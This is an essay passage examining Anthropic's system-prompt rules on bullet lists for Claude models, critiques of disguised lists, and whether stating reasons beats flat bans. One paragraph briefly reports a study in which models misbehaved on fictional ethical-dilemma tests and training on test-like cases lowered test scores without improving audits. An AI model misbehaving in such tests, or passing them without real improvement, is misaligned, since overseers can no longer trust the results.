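The rewrite is only six words longer. It explains why the old chain ran smoothly on the same sprockets, why the slipping happens on hills, and what an earlier chain change would prevent. Joining the original sentences with "moreover" and "additionally" would have made them look more like prose without explaining any of this.

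### Whether the ban was to blame

Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a Russian page with the prompt in English, mostly supports Breunig's description of the old rule. The prompt mentions clarity and a natural tone, but it gives an explicit reason for only one of its rules about lists, the one on declining a task. It also repeats the advice to write lists within sentences, which could easily encourage the style Breunig dislikes.

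The case against the rule is weaker for Opus 5, because none of the three versions of its prompt that Anthropic has published, from July to November 2026, contains the ban. All three allow lists wherever they help with clarity. If Opus 5 still wrote disguised lists, something other than the published rule must have caused them. A private version of the prompt might have contained a ban, but there is no evidence of one on the published pages.

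Earlier models are a problem for the diagnosis too. Anthropic gave nearly the same ban to Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and Breunig doesn't accuse them of writing this way, though that may only be because the post is about newer models. If the earlier models' prose really was better, the ban alone isn't enough to cause the problem.

One possible explanation is that newer models follow instructions more closely. Breunig suggests this when discussing a different rule. Anthropic had told Claude to run one search for a single fact, three to five for a medium task, and five to ten for deeper research. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced these numbers with advice to use as many searches as the answer needed and no more. Breunig suspects that Claude had been following the old numbers too literally. Similarly, an older model that only partly obeyed the ban on lists might have used a sensible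 number of them, while one that obeyed it fully would use none, even in the router instructions. This would also explain why Anthropic keeps the ban for Opus 4.8.

Training alone could produce the same style, since rubrics can reward brief mentions of many points. If a model has learned to write that way, banning bullets will remove the bullets but leave the brief mentions. This is only a guess about Claude, but unlike the ban, it would explain the style of both Fable 5 and Opus 5.

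Anthropic's later changes suggest that it had noticed a problem with Opus 5's style. In its prompt of 30 October 2026, the company told the model to write plainly, as a knowledgeable person would talk, and to prefer short, direct sentences to compressed or clever ones. That addresses the compression Breunig complained about, but it does less for the missing connections, because every sentence in the first bicycle answer is already short and direct.

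Breunig compared two prompts and gave an impression of the models' writing, but didn't include sample answers or run a test. The diagnosis is therefore one observer's opinion, though plausible for Fable 5. Anyone with API access could check it by asking Fable 5 the same hundred questions with the old rule, the new rule and no rule. If the disguised lists appeared only with the old rule, Breunig would be right about the cause.

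### The rule for Fable 5.1

Breunig worked from a leaked copy of the Fable 5.1 prompt, but the official version, dated 1 September, has the same rules about lists. Anthropic published it in English on a German page, *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

Claude may now use lists when someone asks for them or when the content is complicated enough that they help with clarity. This is a much lower bar than "essential", and the router instructions would easily meet it. The prompt no longer bans lists in reports and explanations, shows how to write lists into sentences, or sets a minimum length for bullets. Claude must still use the least formatting needed for clarity, leave formatting out when asked, and avoid bullets when declining a request.

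The new part is that Claude should use no formatting in friendly, personal and emotional chats. Anthropic explains that formatting makes a conversation feel more formal and professional, which may not suit a personal one. The research on emotional conversations supports this argument from register only indirectly, but Claude can reason from it when a case doesn't quite fit the rule.

For example, someone might ask for a note to put in their child's lunchbox. The request is practical and the chat isn't especially emotional, so the rule as worded barely applies. But the note is personal, and a header would make it read like a memo. A model that understood the reason for the rule would leave the header out.

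Claude can also use the reason for the rule to decide when to make an exception. It could number the morning's phone calls for the person whose mother has just died, even though a strict reading would rule out any formatting. Forgetting a call would matter more than a slightly formal tone.

However, Anthropic's reason covers tone but not logic. For explanations, Claude's only test now is whether a list helps with clarity, and a bulleted answer about mould can look clear even when the reader can't easily work out what causes what. The old ban at least pushed such answers towards prose. A better replacement might be "Explain causes in paragraphs, because a list tends to leave out how one point leads to the next." This reason would count against the first bicycle answer as well as the bullets. A model that only deleted the bullets would satisfy a ban but still wouldn't show how the points connect.

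Other changes in the same prompt could work against connected prose. Willison notes that Anthropic added an instruction to be focused, brief and concise. Anthropic also wants answers to be quick to scan and every word to add something new. A model told to save words may cut "so" and "because" first, since they add no new facts. Any change in the quality of Fable 5.1's writing could come from these instructions or from changes to the model itself, so it wouldn't isolate the effect of the new rule about lists.

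### Reasons, rules and examples

Anthropic has moved away from firm rules in other products too. The prompt for *Claude Code*, its tool for programmers, used to tell Claude to write no comments in code by default and never to write long ones. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* acknowledges that such guidance was wrong for some requests and recommends letting Claude use its judgement. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes Tariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, as saying that examples tend to constrain the new models. Anthropic now tries to steer them through context instead of flat prohibitions.

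These are reports from a company about its own product. They support shorter and less rigid prompts, but they don't separate the effect of giving a reason from the effect of deleting a bad rule. The new rule for Fable 5.1 gives a reason and also replaces a bad rule.

The closest experiments are in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. Training on cases that resembled the test also reduced misbehaviour on the test, but it didn't improve behaviour in separate audits. This fits the idea that a model which has learned the reasoning can apply it more widely. However, the experiments changed the models through training, which a reason in a system prompt doesn't do, and they didn't test formatting.

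Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of situations. If training has this limitation, one sentence about formal tone may have it too.

Even without an experiment, it's clear that giving Claude the reason for a rule helps it explain its behaviour to users. In the November prompt for Opus 4.8, Anthropic tells Claude not to explain its behaviour by referring to its system prompt, because that replaces Claude's actual reasoning with rules the person can't see. But in the same prompt, Anthropic bans lists in documents without giving a reason. If someone asks Opus 4.8 why its installation guide has no numbered steps, the model has to invent a justification or offer none. Fable 5.1 could at least tell a user why it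 left bullets out of a personal conversation, because its prompt includes the reason.

Examples can undermine a rule when they don't match it. The Fable 5.1 prompt includes a sample reply in which Claude declines to make a close copy of the cover of *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*, then offers two alternatives as a numbered list, though they would fit in a sentence. If bullets make a refusal feel less caring, numbers presumably do too, even though they technically break no rule.

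Claude may copy the sample more closely than it follows the rule. Willison tried another request from the prompt, for a birthday banner with a blue hedgehog. Anthropic's sample reply proposes a skateboarding axolotl instead, and Fable 5.1 replied with almost the same words and the same axolotl. This was a single trial with the exact request from the example, so close copying was expected. Even so, a developer who wants fewer lists should probably check the examples in a prompt before adding another rule.

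### How well models obey formatting rules

Freeburg's essay test showed that models are good at following a simple ban in a single message. Anthropic asks more of Claude, which has to follow a rule throughout a conversation and decide each time whether it applies. Instructions to ChatGPT and GPT-5 reportedly lose their effect as a conversation goes on, so a model that follows a rule in one message may break it later.

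To test the Fable 5.1 rule, someone has to decide which conversations are personal, and reasonable people will disagree about some of them. Paired requests would help here too. For example, two people could ask for a plan for moving house, one excited about the move and the other leaving a marriage. The test could also repeat each request after twenty messages of ordinary conversation to see whether the model still follows the rule.

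Counting bullets can't detect disguised lists, so the first bicycle answer would get a perfect score. Asking readers whether the new chain is faulty would expose the problem.
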